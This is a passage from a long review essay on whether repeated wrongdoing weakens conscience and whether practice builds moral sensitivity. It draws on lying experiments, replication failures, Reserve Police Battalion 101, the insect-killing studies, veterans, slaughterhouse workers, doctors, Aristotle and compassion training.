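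Belot and Van de Ven used a more direct test. In their first experiment, 138 students played sellers and buyers. The seller drew a card showing whether his product was good or bad, then told the buyer, truthfully or not, which it was. Some sellers started with a strong incentive to lie, earning €30 if the buyer believed the product was good and nothing otherwise. Later their incentive was weaker, at €18 if the buyer believed it was good and €12 otherwise. If lying makes further lying easier, these sellers should then have lied more than sellers who had started with the weak incentive.

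When sellers who had started with a strong incentive to lie switched to a weak one, their rate of lying about bad products fell from 87% to 27%. That was lower than the 48% rate among sellers who started with the weak incentive. Belot and Van de Ven considered whether the sellers who switched were compensating for their earlier lies. But a second experiment showed that people also lied less over time when the incentive stayed weak throughout, and after correcting for this trend the difference was no longer statistically significant. Each seller had only a few bad products to lie about, so the experiments can't rule out an effect of longer practice.

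Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, gave people far more practice. In their first experiment, 40 people reported 90 private die rolls while memorising strings of letters. Honest reports would average 3.5. Participants averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so the excess fell by more than a third, although the drop could be chance (p = 0.052). The researchers suggested that people had got used to the money, since every roll seemed to add to their pay. This would be habituation to the reward rather than to guilt, and would make people more honest.

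To test this, their second experiment included blocks in which one randomly chosen roll decided the pay, much as one trial did in the penny-jar experiment. If Garrett's result applied here, lying should have increased in these blocks. The 46 participants reported 180 rolls each, and their lying didn't change reliably under either payment rule. The letter task may have interfered, since remembering longer strings made people lie less. Still, anyone who thinks lying usually escalates has to explain why it didn't here.

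One possible explanation is that people can raise a guess about pennies by 50p at a time, with no clear point at which a generous estimate becomes a lie, whereas someone who rolls a two knows that reporting a three would be a lie. If so, repetition may make wrongdoing easier mainly when people can avoid admitting to themselves what they are doing.

### How reliable is research on dishonesty?

Research on dishonesty has a poor record. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) used a method called z-curve to analyse 286 statistical tests from 99 articles published before 2019. When researchers mostly publish successes, their results pile up just past the threshold for statistical significance, with a gap below it. Z-curve uses the shape of that pile to estimate how strong the studies really were.

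Bartoš estimated that exact repetitions would succeed only 38% of the time, with a plausible range of 26% to 49%. Just over two-thirds of the published tests were significant, but he estimated that about 8% of all tests run, including unpublished ones, were. As many as 59% of the significant findings could be false positives, though the range is 22% to 100%. He coded the tests alone, but replacing a quarter of them with simulated results from good studies made no meaningful difference.

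These averages don't show that any particular study is wrong. Bartoš says that findings with large samples and very small p-values are the most likely to replicate. By that standard, the growth of self-serving lies in the penny-jar task (p = 0.001 when the lies hurt the partner) is more credible than the scanner results. The effect of the running count in Experiment 3 was also statistically strong, but it came from only 79 people.

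Two famous replication failures concern ways of reminding people of morality. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students cheated less on a number puzzle after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Among students who could cheat, those who had tried to recall the commandments claimed to have solved 2.77 puzzles on average, while those who had recalled ten books claimed 4.22. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, following a plan that the original researchers had approved. In the main analysis of 4,674 people, students who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles than the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

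The other failure is a 2012 paper by five researchers, including Mazar and Ariely, which reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, working with all five original researchers, failed to replicate the result in *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End* (2020). The blog Data Colada then published evidence against the data in one of the paper's studies, and PNAS retracted the paper in September 2021 (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*). Mazar (2023), in *Living #100*, confirms the retraction and says that several further replication attempts also found no effect. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later questioned the data in another of the paper's studies, but said that, as far as its writers knew, Ariely had no part in collecting those data.

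Ariely also co-wrote both the penny-jar study and the work on continuous cheating. The retraction makes independent replication of both more important, though it is not evidence that their data are wrong. Reeck and Ariely have posted the data from their first three experiments for others to check. They describe all the data they re-analysed as other teams' work, but some of it comes from the penny-jar study, so it provides less independent replication than they suggest. The two failures are also a reason to be cautious about the running count, which likewise drew people's attention to their own honesty. It may work better than a list of commandments because it shows people what they are doing, but another laboratory needs to test it.

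### Weaker feeling, better excuses, habit or safety

Suppose lying does grow in some situations. If lies told to help someone else cause little guilt to begin with, fading guilt would explain why people told larger and larger lies for themselves but not for their partners. It doesn't easily explain why a running count of answers would make such a difference, unless seeing the count revived the guilt.

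The slot-machine experiment fits the idea of better excuses. Among people who kept winning, continuous cheating rose only slightly, from 19.0% in the first round to 26.2% in the second, and was still 26.2% in the fourth. Among those who kept losing, it rose from 38.3% to 66.0%. Both groups had the same practice, but only the losers had a grievance that grew with each round. They also had more money to win back, so a stronger motive, rather than an excuse, might explain the result.

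Reeck and Ariely's re-analysis of Welsh's data also seems to support the explanation based on excuses, because people's acceptance of excuses statistically accounted for part of the difference between gradual and abrupt change. But every continuous cheater had begun an unbroken run of higher-paying answers before the researchers asked about excuses, so people may have cheated first and found the excuses afterwards.

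Habit is consistent with the faster answers, and it would explain why a running count helps, since the count makes people notice what they are doing. It explains the penny jar results less well, because a habit would lead people to repeat the same lie rather than tell a bigger one.

People may also learn that nobody checks. In the penny-jar and dots experiments, the researchers could compare the answers with the truth, so a cautious participant might start with small lies and grow bolder when nobody objected. Someone who rolls a die in private knows from the start that nobody can catch him, which might be why lying doesn't clearly increase in die-roll experiments. However, Belot and Van de Ven could also see their sellers' cards, and their sellers lied less over time. Researchers could test this explanation by letting half the participants in the penny-jar task submit their answers in a way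 that plainly can't be traced to them. If lies grow because people learn that lying is safe, this group's lies should be large from the first jar and grow little.

Whichever explanation is right, the change seems to depend heavily on the situation. When Reeck and Ariely re-analysed data from the 25 people scanned in the penny-jar study, 52% lied continuously by the end of the block in which lying helped them and hurt their partner, but only 8% of the same people did so when lying cost them money. Belot's sellers became more honest as soon as lying paid less. Falling dishonesty doesn't prove that guilt has returned, though, because a person whose conscience had stopped working might also lie less when he had less to gain.

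## Can long experience of harming others silence conscience?

Experiments on cheating last an hour or two and do the victim very little harm. If repetition can end conscience altogether, the clearest cases should be people who have killed many times over months or years. Some of them describe such a change. Jarrett (2012), in *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)*, quotes Jean-Baptiste Murangira, who killed people in Rwanda, as saying that killing was obligatory at first but "afterwards, we got used to it". He could have meant that his guilt faded, that the blood stopped disgusting him, or that he came to think the killing was right.

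### The policemen at Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit made up largely of middle-aged, working-class men from Hamburg. According to an Illinois State University report on a lecture by the historian Christopher Browning, within 16 months its roughly 450 members shot 39,000 Jews and deported another 44,000 to the Treblinka extermination camp.

The German Reserve Police Battalion 101 began killing on 13 July 1942 in the Polish village of Józefów, where its men shot about 1,500 Jews at close range. Their commander, Major Trapp, wept and offered to excuse men who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen accepted, and others started shooting and then withdrew. According to LitCharts' study guide to Browning's *Ordinary Men*, about 80% of the men who started shooting continued until all the victims were dead.

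*Ordinary Men* (Browning, 2024; first published 1992) argues that killing, rather than earlier experience of war, made these men brutal. Most had never fired a shot in combat. Killing grew easier as the horror of the first massacre gave way to routine. Browning estimates that between 10 and 20% of the battalion never became killers. Of the others, some grew enthusiastic and volunteered for firing squads, while a larger group killed when they had to but did not look for opportunities.

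This looks like habituation, but the men's distress may have fallen partly because they were now at a greater distance from the deaths than at Józefów. For the largest shootings, the Germans brought in other units to do the killing. When the battalion emptied ghettos, its men forced people onto trains and did not see them die. Browning says they hardly felt responsible for these later operations. Distance can't be the whole explanation, since the men also went on shooting people face to face, particularly when they hunted for Jews in hiding.

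Some men's reluctance appears to have survived. Members of the larger group sometimes refrained from killing, against standing orders, when nobody was checking. One officer, Captain Hoffmann, developed crippling stomach cramps, which Browning attributes at least partly to the killings. Hoffmann hid the cramps for as long as he could because he wanted to keep his command. If Browning is right, Hoffmann's body kept reacting to something he was determined to continue doing, although a diagnosis made from documents decades later is speculative.

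It is also unclear how much of the men's distress was moral. Those who stopped shooting at Józefów mostly gave physical disgust as their reason. The policemen could have got used to the gore, as paramedics do, while their guilt stayed the same, or they could have felt little guilt to begin with.

### Did the killers think it was wrong?

In *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen argues that most Germans had absorbed a hatred of Jews so extreme that they considered the extermination just. In his view, they needed no practice to overcome their consciences, because they had no qualms about it to begin with.

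His main evidence is how willing the killers were. He says no German was ever seriously punished for refusing to kill Jews, and officers told the men of at least nine police battalions that they didn't have to take part. One man from Battalion 101 testified that so many volunteered for the firing squads that some had to stay behind. Others ordered photographs of the killings as souvenirs. A member of another battalion said it had never occurred to him that his orders could be unjust, because he believed that Jews were criminals who had caused Germany's decline.

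If Goldhagen is right, these men resemble Aristotle's self-indulgent person, who feels no regret because he sees nothing wrong in what he does. They should then have felt guilty once they stopped believing the propaganda, and at least one of them may have. Goldhagen quotes a perpetrator who suddenly realised after the war that what he had believed about the Jews was "all a base lie". His conscience evidently survived, even if it did not respond while he killed.

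Browning accepts that many killers were willing but doubts that they shared a single belief. In the town of Mir, in what is now Belarus, a Jewish survivor called Oswald Rufeisen passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post. Three of the 13 policemen there never took part in operations against Jews, and nobody seemed to mind. Some of the others killed with enthusiasm. But Rufeisen had the impression that the policemen generally thought of these operations, unlike fighting partisans, as dirty and preferred not to talk about them. Rufeisen had no reason to excuse the policemen, so his account is better evidence than their own that some sense of wrongdoing survived months of killing, though it is still only his impression of what they thought.

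Battalion 101 also included 14 young men from Luxembourg, which Germany had annexed in 1940. If they killed as readily as the Germans, a specifically German hatred cannot have been necessary. One German witness said they were present at every operation. Two of the Luxembourgers later wrote accounts of resisting the Germans that didn't mention Jews, and Browning argues that if they had refused to shoot, they would have claimed credit for it. That is plausible, but we can't infer what they felt from their silence.

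### Testimony twenty years later

Most evidence of how the men of Battalion 101 felt comes from interrogations in the 1960s. The men were talking to investigators who might prosecute them, so they had good reason to exaggerate their distress. Goldhagen therefore excludes anything a perpetrator said in his own defence unless other evidence supports it. Browning objects that this guarantees Goldhagen's conclusion, because nearly all the killers will seem willing if a historian throws out every uncorroborated report of reluctance.

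He gives the example of a policeman who told investigators in November 1964 that he remembered only a few minor deportations. Two days later he came back uninvited and said he had deliberately missed the fourth man he was supposed to shoot at Józefów, run into the woods, vomited, and sat alone for two or three hours. He said he had returned "to unburden my conscience".

He may have hoped for leniency, but he had already given a safer answer and nobody had asked him to change it. So his guilt, or at least his need to confess, had probably lasted 22 years. But he had broken down on the first day, so his case doesn't show what happened to men who killed for 16 months and never came back to say anything.

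The record also provides no good test of whether the change was specific to one kind of victim. Goldhagen points out that Trapp wept when the battalion first shot Poles in reprisal, in September 1942, while his men were killing Jews without restraint. Browning replies that Trapp had also wept at Józefów. He adds that in January 1943 a group of policemen on their way to the cinema left to punish a Polish village after an attack on a German policeman. They learned during the operation that the policeman had survived, but still shot 12 to 15 elderly people, burned the village, and went back to the cinema.

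By then their indifference clearly extended beyond Jews. If killing Jews had made them indifferent to Poles too, that would be a much broader loss than habituation normally produces. But nobody knows whether they would have refused to shoot elderly Poles in June 1942, before they had killed anyone.

### The insect-killing experiments

Psychologists can't ask volunteers to kill people, so in 2007 Andy Martens and colleagues led volunteers to believe they were killing woodlice in a converted coffee grinder. Improbable Research's *Dr. Martens' Extermination Machine* (2012) describes how a hidden stopper kept the woodlice away from the blades while scraps of paper made a realistic grinding noise. Volunteers told to put more woodlice in the grinder at the start went on to put more in when they could choose the number.

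Participants may simply have become better at using the machine. To test this, the researchers asked people to put either one insect or five into the machine, then let them continue at their own pace. Some participants knew that the insects would survive. According to the abstract in *Crossing the Line* (Lewis, 2010), starting with five insects led to more killing only among people who thought the deaths were real.

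Martens and Kosloff (2012), in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, then tested whether the same people killed more over time. According to Jarrett, each of 50 students had two 12-second rounds to put as many woodlice as they liked into the grinder, and half knew that the killing was simulated.

| What participants believed | Insects in round 1 | Insects in round 2 |
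|---|---|---|
| The insects were dying | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| The insects were safe | about 5.5 | about 5.5 |

If the people who knew the insects were safe show how fast anyone would go without reluctance, then reluctance lowered the others' count by about 5.5 − 4.6 = 0.9 insects in the first round and 5.5 − 5.4 = 0.1 in the second. Almost 90% of the effect disappeared within a minute or so. This is a rough figure from two small groups, but if it is anywhere near right, the participants probably hesitated because the task was unpleasant and a little strange, then sped up after finding that the machine worked and the researcher did not object. That seems more likely than that they were losing a moral conviction.

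Fading reluctance also can't explain everything in the earlier experiment. Someone who has lost all reluctance should kill as many insects as someone who knows the killing is simulated, but no more. Yet among people who started with five, those who believed the killing was real went on to kill more than those who knew it was simulated, so something else must have been pushing them to continue. Martens and Kosloff suggest that people kill again partly to justify having killed already, since they can't bring the victim back or make amends. That would be closer to making excuses than to habituation, and would mean that killing still troubled them.

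These results support each other, but they come from overlapping teams led by the same psychologist. Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*, used the insect task in another laboratory but varied how human or how lowly the insects seemed. People were more willing to kill insects that seemed less human, but they reported less guilt afterwards in only two of the four experiments. People who felt less guilty also tended to see their actions as more justified. So guilt about killing can vary considerably with how people think about the victim, even without repetition.

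The experiments show that killing can escalate quickly, but no one tested whether the participants' reluctance to kill had returned a month later, or whether they had become more willing to hurt other animals, such as mice.

### Soldiers who are still distressed years later

Studies of veterans mostly find that those who have killed feel more troubled than those who have not, which is the opposite of what would be expected if killing silenced conscience. In 2009, the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues proposed a model of moral injury, meaning lasting distress from having done, allowed or witnessed something one believes to be wrong. They regarded these veterans' guilt and shame as signs of an intact conscience.

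In a 2010 study of 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq, Shira Maguen and colleagues found that 40% reported killing someone or being responsible for a death. Those who did had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and more trouble with alcohol, anger and relationships, even after the researchers allowed for how much combat they had seen. Rachel MacNair had found a similar link between killing and post-traumatic symptoms in a national survey of Vietnam veterans, many years after the war. She called this perpetration-induced traumatic stress, to make clear that people can be traumatised by their own actions as well as by those of others.

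The Vietnam data are particularly relevant to recovery because the veterans had long since stopped killing. Many still had nightmares and intrusive memories. But post-traumatic symptoms aren't the same as guilt. A soldier's dreams about a man he shot may come from the terror he felt at the time. Killing also tends to happen in the most dangerous moments of a battle, and a questionnaire about combat may not capture that danger. The evidence is more convincing when veterans say they feel guilty or can't forgive themselves, as those with moral injury often do.

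Numbness makes these cases harder to interpret because feeling detached from other people is a symptom of post-traumatic stress. A veteran who says he no longer feels anything about the people he killed may have got used to killing, or he may be ill. Treatment could help distinguish these two explanations. If his guilt returned as the numbness lifted, he could not have permanently lost his conscience.

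Killing can also become easier while remaining distressing afterwards. The American general S.L.A. Marshall claimed after the Second World War that only 15 to 20% of infantrymen had fired their weapons in combat, and he attributed this to a deep resistance to killing in most people. Scientific American's *Why Soldiers Get a Kick Out of Killing* notes that critics have challenged his figures, but that the army changed its training in response to them so that more soldiers would fire. Soldiers trained this way might shoot without hesitating and still feel guilty later. French and Jack (2018), in *Dehumanizing the Enemy*, argue that certain moral sentiments affect soldiers' mental health, and that armies should account for this in training and leading troops.

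None of this proves that repeated killing leaves conscience unharmed. Moral injury can follow a single act, such as shooting at a car that turns out to contain a family. To find out what repetition does, researchers would have to compare soldiers who killed once with soldiers who killed many times, and separate guilt about the first death from guilt about the last.

### Slaughterhouse work

Slaughterhouse workers kill far more often than most soldiers, and some do it for decades. Jessica Slade and Emma Alleyne reviewed 14 studies of these workers in the early 2020s. The workers had poorer mental health than comparison groups, particularly more depression and anxiety, and some of their ways of coping with the job were harmful. Long practice therefore does not leave them generally untroubled.

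Slaughterhouse workers' distress may not come from killing. The work is also dangerous, exhausting and badly paid, and many workers are migrants with few other choices. Most studies tested workers only once, so they can't show whether someone's feelings about killing animals faded over the years. A worker who feels nothing may never have thought that killing animals for food was wrong, in which case his lack of feeling doesn't show that habit silenced his conscience.

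If slaughterhouse work dulled people's reactions to suffering in general, we might expect workers to become more violent towards people. Slade and Alleyne found some evidence linking slaughterhouses with antisocial behaviour, and with sexual offences specifically, but concluded that the research did not support a link with violent crime. Part of this evidence compares crime in areas with and without slaughterhouses. Such comparisons are weak evidence that indifference spreads from animals to people, because a slaughterhouse can change a town in many ways, and the comparisons do not show who committed the crimes or how long they had worked there.

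### Who stays and who leaves

Selection can make a group seem to lose its conscience, because the members who feel guiltiest are likely to leave, as with the clerks who falsified their expenses.

Imagine that 100 policemen rate their distress after a first massacre from 0 to 100. Twenty give it 90, another 60 give it 60, and the remaining 20 give it 20. The average is 58. For a later shooting, the 20 least distressed men volunteer, and their officer orders another 20 from the middle group to join them. If everyone feels exactly as he did before, the average distress in the new squad is

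(20 × 20 + 20 × 60) ÷ 40 = 40

A witness who saw both shootings would notice much calmer killers the second time, and might conclude that they had got used to it.

The numbers are invented, but the process is realistic for Battalion 101. Lieutenant Buchmann refused to order his men to shoot women and children at Józefów and kept out of later operations against Jews, while enthusiastic men volunteered. Browning finds little sign that the authorities had picked the battalion for brutality, although a quarter of its ordinary members belonged to the Nazi Party. Selection therefore mattered more within the battalion than in its recruitment. But it can't explain the individual men who said that killing had become easier for them over time.

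People also select themselves into and out of laboratory experiments. Three people left the 2012 insect experiment after reading the consent form, and they may have been the ones who would have minded most. When Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) gave people a choice of unpleasant tasks, those who scored higher on a measure of sadism were more likely to volunteer to kill insects. A study of people who kill for a living would probably include more people with high sadism scores than a study of the general population.

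Research on American prisons has the same problem. In a 2005 study that Webber describes, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo found that guards who carried out executions accepted more of the justifications Bandura calls moral disengagement than guards who had no contact with condemned prisoners. Carrying out executions may lead guards to adopt such justifications, but guards who already accept them may be more willing to join an execution team. Executioners' need for justifications suggests that the act could still trouble them.

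People who leave violent groups can provide evidence about whether conscience recovers. Browning discusses John Steiner's research on men who had volunteered for the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the death camps. Steiner believed that the SS had attracted violent men, but found that they went back to obeying the law after the war. This shows that their behaviour depended heavily on their situation. It provides little evidence about remorse, since a man can obey the law for the rest of his life because he has no reason to break it.

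### Doctors and other people's pain

Doctors also hurt people repeatedly, with needles and scalpels, and most stay committed to their patients' welfare. In 2007, Yawei Cheng and colleagues scanned the brains of doctors who practised acupuncture and of people with no such experience. Both groups watched needles going into someone's body and cotton buds touching it. In the inexperienced group, the needles activated regions that are also active when people feel pain themselves. The doctors did not show this response, but regions associated with self-control and with understanding other people's minds were more active. They also rated the needles as less painful and less unpleasant to watch.

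Jean Decety and colleagues used a faster measure in 2010, recording electrical activity from the scalp. Other people's brains began to respond differently to needles and cotton buds after about a tenth of a second, but doctors' brains showed no difference, either then or later. The researchers suggested that doctors damp down their response very early, which leaves them more attention for helping the patient.

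A person can stop reacting to someone's pain without caring less about that person, so weaker reactions in soldiers or players of violent games don't necessarily show a loss of concern. But a doctor's lack of reaction to a needle has an innocent explanation that a killer's lack of reaction does not, because she knows that the needle does little harm and is meant to help. To test whether her lack of reaction is limited to medical procedures, researchers would need to show her an injury she cannot treat, or one inflicted out of cruelty. If she reacted to that as strongly as other people do, her training would have changed her response to medical procedures but not her response to harm.

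Neither study can show that practice changed the doctors, because people who are calm around needles may be more likely to become acupuncturists. It is better to follow medical students through their training, as Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues did with 456 students at a medical school in Philadelphia. The students filled in an empathy questionnaire up to five times. In results published in 2009, their scores held steady for two years and then fell in the third, when the students started to spend most of their time with patients.

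Jerry Colliver and colleagues replied in 2010 that such reports were "greatly exaggerated". They re-examined 11 studies and found that the average changes were very small compared with the range of the scales. Many students didn't complete the later questionnaires, and those who did were rating their own empathy. A student who has met real patients may rate herself lower because she now better understands what empathy requires. So it isn't clear that medical training reduces empathy by much, and there is no sign that training eliminates it.

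Research on killing lacks even this kind of evidence. MacNair's veterans were tested long after they had killed, but not before, and the insect experiments tested the same people twice within minutes. None of the studies measured people's guilt before they first harmed anyone, again after years of doing it, and again years after they stopped. An army could come closest by questioning recruits before combat and following them for decades, including those who leave early. It would have to ask them about the killing and about wrongs unlike anything they had done in war. A veteran who judged both to be wrong but felt no guilt about either would be the first good candidate for someone whose conscience had been permanently silenced by repetition.

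## Can practice make people more morally sensitive?

If repeated wrongdoing can weaken conscience, practice in acting well might strengthen it. Aristotle thought people acquire every virtue of character by practicing it. Nobody has followed people through an upbringing based on such practice and measured their consciences along the way. But researchers have taught ethics to dental students, trained volunteers in compassion, and checked what students bought for lunch after a class on the ethics of eating meat.

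### Becoming just by acting justly

In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that nobody has the virtues by nature. A stone naturally falls, and throwing it up ten thousand times won't train it to rise, but upbringing can make a person's character good or bad. He adds that the virtues aren't contrary to nature either, because people are naturally able to acquire them. This is a weaker claim than Mencius's, since people could have that ability without any inborn inclination towards goodness.

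Aristotle compares virtue to a craft. People become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, but bad playing also produces bad players, which is why learners need teachers. Similarly, people become brave by repeatedly standing firm in danger and cowardly by repeatedly running away.

Aristotle judges people's moral progress by what they enjoy. Someone who gives up a pleasure but resents doing so is not yet temperate, because a temperate person gives it up gladly. So practice has to change people's feelings as well as their conduct.

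Aristotle thought people become just by doing just acts. This seems circular, because anyone who does just acts is surely just already. He replies that a pupil can write a correct sentence by luck, or because somebody told him what to write, without knowing any grammar. In the same way, a girl who returns a borrowed toy because her father told her to has done what a just person would do, but she isn't yet just. To be just, she would have to know what she was doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a settled character.

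This removes the contradiction but leaves a harder problem. The girl can start returning toys because her father orders her to, but she might learn only to obey him. It isn't clear why returning toys on his orders would ever make her want to do it for its own sake.

Burnyeat (1980) argues in *Aristotle on Learning to be Good* that the girl can hear and believe that just acts are good without having really learned it. She learns it when she comes to love such acts and so enjoys doing them. Burnyeat compares this to learning to enjoy music or skiing, where a person has to take part to find out what there is to enjoy. Smith (1988) explains that, on Burnyeat's reading, practice gives people a kind of knowledge as well as habits.

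Scholars disagree about how much practice teaches. *The Learner’s Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* argues that learners can start with ordinary motives, because doing a just act reveals something that watching others do it does not. Harley, in *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, denies that practice itself teaches people to recognise an act as noble.

The comparison with skiing also suggests a weakness in Burnyeat's answer, because many people try skiing and hate it. Practice gives the girl a chance to enjoy being fair, but if the other children never return her toys, she may conclude that being fair leaves her worse off.

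### Why repetition can dull one response and strengthen another

Aristotle's brave person becomes less afraid and readier to stand firm. The English bishop Joseph Butler generalised this in *The Analogy of Religion* (1736). He thought that repetition weakens feelings that simply come over us but strengthens habits of acting. A man who regularly seeks out and helps people in distress will gradually become less moved by their misery but readier to help. Butler warned that someone who only thinks and talks about virtue may harden himself against it, because his feelings fade and he forms no habit of acting well.

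Butler's principle fits the doctors who react less than other people to the sight of needles but go on caring for their patients. It also explains why repeatedly reading about a scandal might only dull the reader's anger, since the reader can usually do nothing about it. Applied to wrongdoing, the principle implies that a clerk who keeps claiming made-up taxi fares gets better at the fraud while his guilt fades.

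Butler and Aristotle can both be right if helpers become less distressed by suffering but take more pleasure in relieving it. But Butler's principle doesn't cover noticing. People often get better at noticing when somebody tells them what they have missed, the way a trainee doctor learns to spot a fracture on an X-ray.

### Teaching professionals to notice

Muriel Bebeau, who developed the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test with Rest and others, concluded that teaching can raise students' scores. These scores are better evidence than students' own opinions of their sensitivity, but students may mainly learn what the raters look for and do no better with a real patient in a busy surgery.

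Simply spending time at dental school doesn't seem to improve moral judgement. *Ethical and moral development* reports on 115 Brazilian students between their first and seventh semesters. Their average score for reasoning from moral principles was lower at each successive stage, from 40.26% to 36.27%. This difference may be due to chance, which would often produce a four-point gap with about 29 students at each stage and scores that typically vary by around 15 points between students. The researchers also tested different students at each stage, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had changed.

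Research on ethics teaching rarely measures behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, note that a 2017 meta-analysis of ethics courses in the sciences did not assess effects on behaviour, because almost all the studies had measured things like moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of professional standards.

Better reasoning may not lead to better conduct. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professors of ethics with other professors on behaviour such as giving to charity, answering students' emails and stealing library books, and found that the ethicists behaved no better. Aristotle similarly complained that most people take refuge in talking about virtue instead of practising it, like patients who listen carefully to their doctors but do nothing they are told.

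### Training compassion

Compassion courses aim to change how people feel. Psychologists who study them distinguish empathy, which here means sharing another person's feelings, from compassion, which is warm concern for that person. In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*, Klimecki, Singer and colleagues (2014) gave 25 women a one-day course in empathy and later one in compassion, and the women practised at home after each. Another 28 women trained their memory instead.

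After the empathy course, videos of people suffering upset the first group more than before. The compassion course reversed this increase in distress and made the women report more positive feelings while they watched. The two courses also increased activity in different parts of the brain. So training can make people respond more to suffering in at least two ways, only one of which is painful.

The researchers did not assign the women to groups at random, and the compassion course always came second. By then the women had spent a lot of time contemplating suffering, so some of their distress may have faded through habituation. The memory group also saw the test videos, but had not done the exercises on suffering. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that women who practised more at home did not change more. This counts against the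 idea that practice made the difference, but with 25 people only a correlation of about .4 or more would have been statistically significant.

Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, tested whether repeated exposure to suffering was enough. They randomly assigned 57 people to three groups. One followed a compassion meditation course on their phones for four weeks, another just became familiar with the suffering people, and the third took a placebo presented as a hormone that increases compassion. Meditation strengthened the response to suffering in a brain region associated with positive feeling. Familiarity could not explain this, but the researchers concluded that a placebo effect explained part of it.

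In a 2013 experiment by Helen Weng and colleagues, 41 adults spent half an hour a day for two weeks practising either compassion or a technique for seeing upsetting events in a better light. They then watched one player treat another unfairly in an online game, and could spend their own money to make up the victim's loss. Those who had practised compassion spent nearly twice as much as the others. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because it measures what people did, but it comes from a single decision soon after the training.

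The research as a whole is less impressive. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil found that meditation modestly increased compassion and empathy but did not reduce aggression or prejudice. Compassion increased only in studies where one of the study's authors taught the course or the comparison group was on a waiting list. Enthusiastic teachers may be better at teaching compassion, but participants may also have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

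Later trials have also found small gains. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* (2023) tested app-based training, which some participants did in pairs. Compassion for others rose by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 60 to 64% of untrained people. Participants got no better at working out what others were thinking, so training people to care doesn't necessarily help them notice what others need.

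Studies of people with years of practice suggest that the kind of meditation matters. In *Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation*, Lutz, Brefczynski-Lewis and colleagues (2008) played sounds of distress to people meditating on compassion. A brain region involved in empathy for pain responded more strongly in experts than in novices. But *Potential Therapeutic Effects of Meditation for Treating Affective Dysregulation* describes long-term meditators who, unlike non-meditators, showed no significantly larger brain response to unpleasant pictures. Perhaps practising concern strengthens the response to suffering, while practising calm weakens it. However, the 2025 review *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* notes that the experts in early studies were mainly Buddhist monks and others who had meditated for years or decades.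 They may have been unusual before they started.

### A class on eating meat

The best evidence that teaching can change moral behaviour outside the laboratory comes from philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. In the 2020 study, about half of 1,143 students read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and received a link to an optional video that included footage of factory farms. The others did the same for an article on giving to charity. Schwitzgebel and colleagues then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect on what the students bought, while Cokelet and Singer predicted a substantial one.

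The researchers repeated the experiment with 730 students (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*). This time all the students studied the ethics of meat, but only about half the discussion groups saw the video. The researchers had receipts for just 113 of the 730 students, and compared these with receipts from 226 students who had not taken the classes.

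| Students | Purchases with meat before | Purchases with meat after |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: charity class | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| 2020: meat class, optional video | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| 2023: no class | 30.7% | 30.4% |
| 2023: meat class without video | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| 2023: meat class with video | 29.6% | 20.9% |

Many of these purchases were drinks and snacks, so the share of meals with meat was higher. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share with meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first study and from 51% to 42% in the second. Hardly anyone seems to have become a vegetarian, and most of the change apparently came from many students buying meat a little less often.

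All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions in the first study were vegetarians, so students may have been copying people they liked. But in the second study, purchases fell about as much among students whose teaching assistants ate meat. The video may have helped, although purchases fell only 4 points more with it than without it (standard error about 3.3 points).

Not every result was positive. In the first study, the researchers also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and 90% of those who used it bought meat, whichever class they had taken. The charity class may even have backfired, since its students were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries.

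### Changed opinions and changed lunches

In the second study, the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. It would be natural to assume that they bought less meat because they had changed their minds, but that explains little of the fall. After the class, 20% of purchases by students who agreed contained meat, compared with 26% for those who did not. If opinion caused that whole 6-point gap, then persuading another 17% of students would lower meat purchases by

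0.17 × 6 ≈ 1 percentage point

while the actual fall was about 7 points. The calculation is rough, because some students who already agreed may have become more convinced. Still, much of the change probably came from something else. The class may have reminded students of a view they already held, put them off meat, or made vegetarian food seem more normal.

The researchers asked the students whether they should feel guilty if they ate factory-farmed meat, and the share who agreed also rose, from 32% to 42%. They did not measure whether the students actually felt guilty. The students may also have started to notice the issue when choosing lunch, but nobody tested that either.

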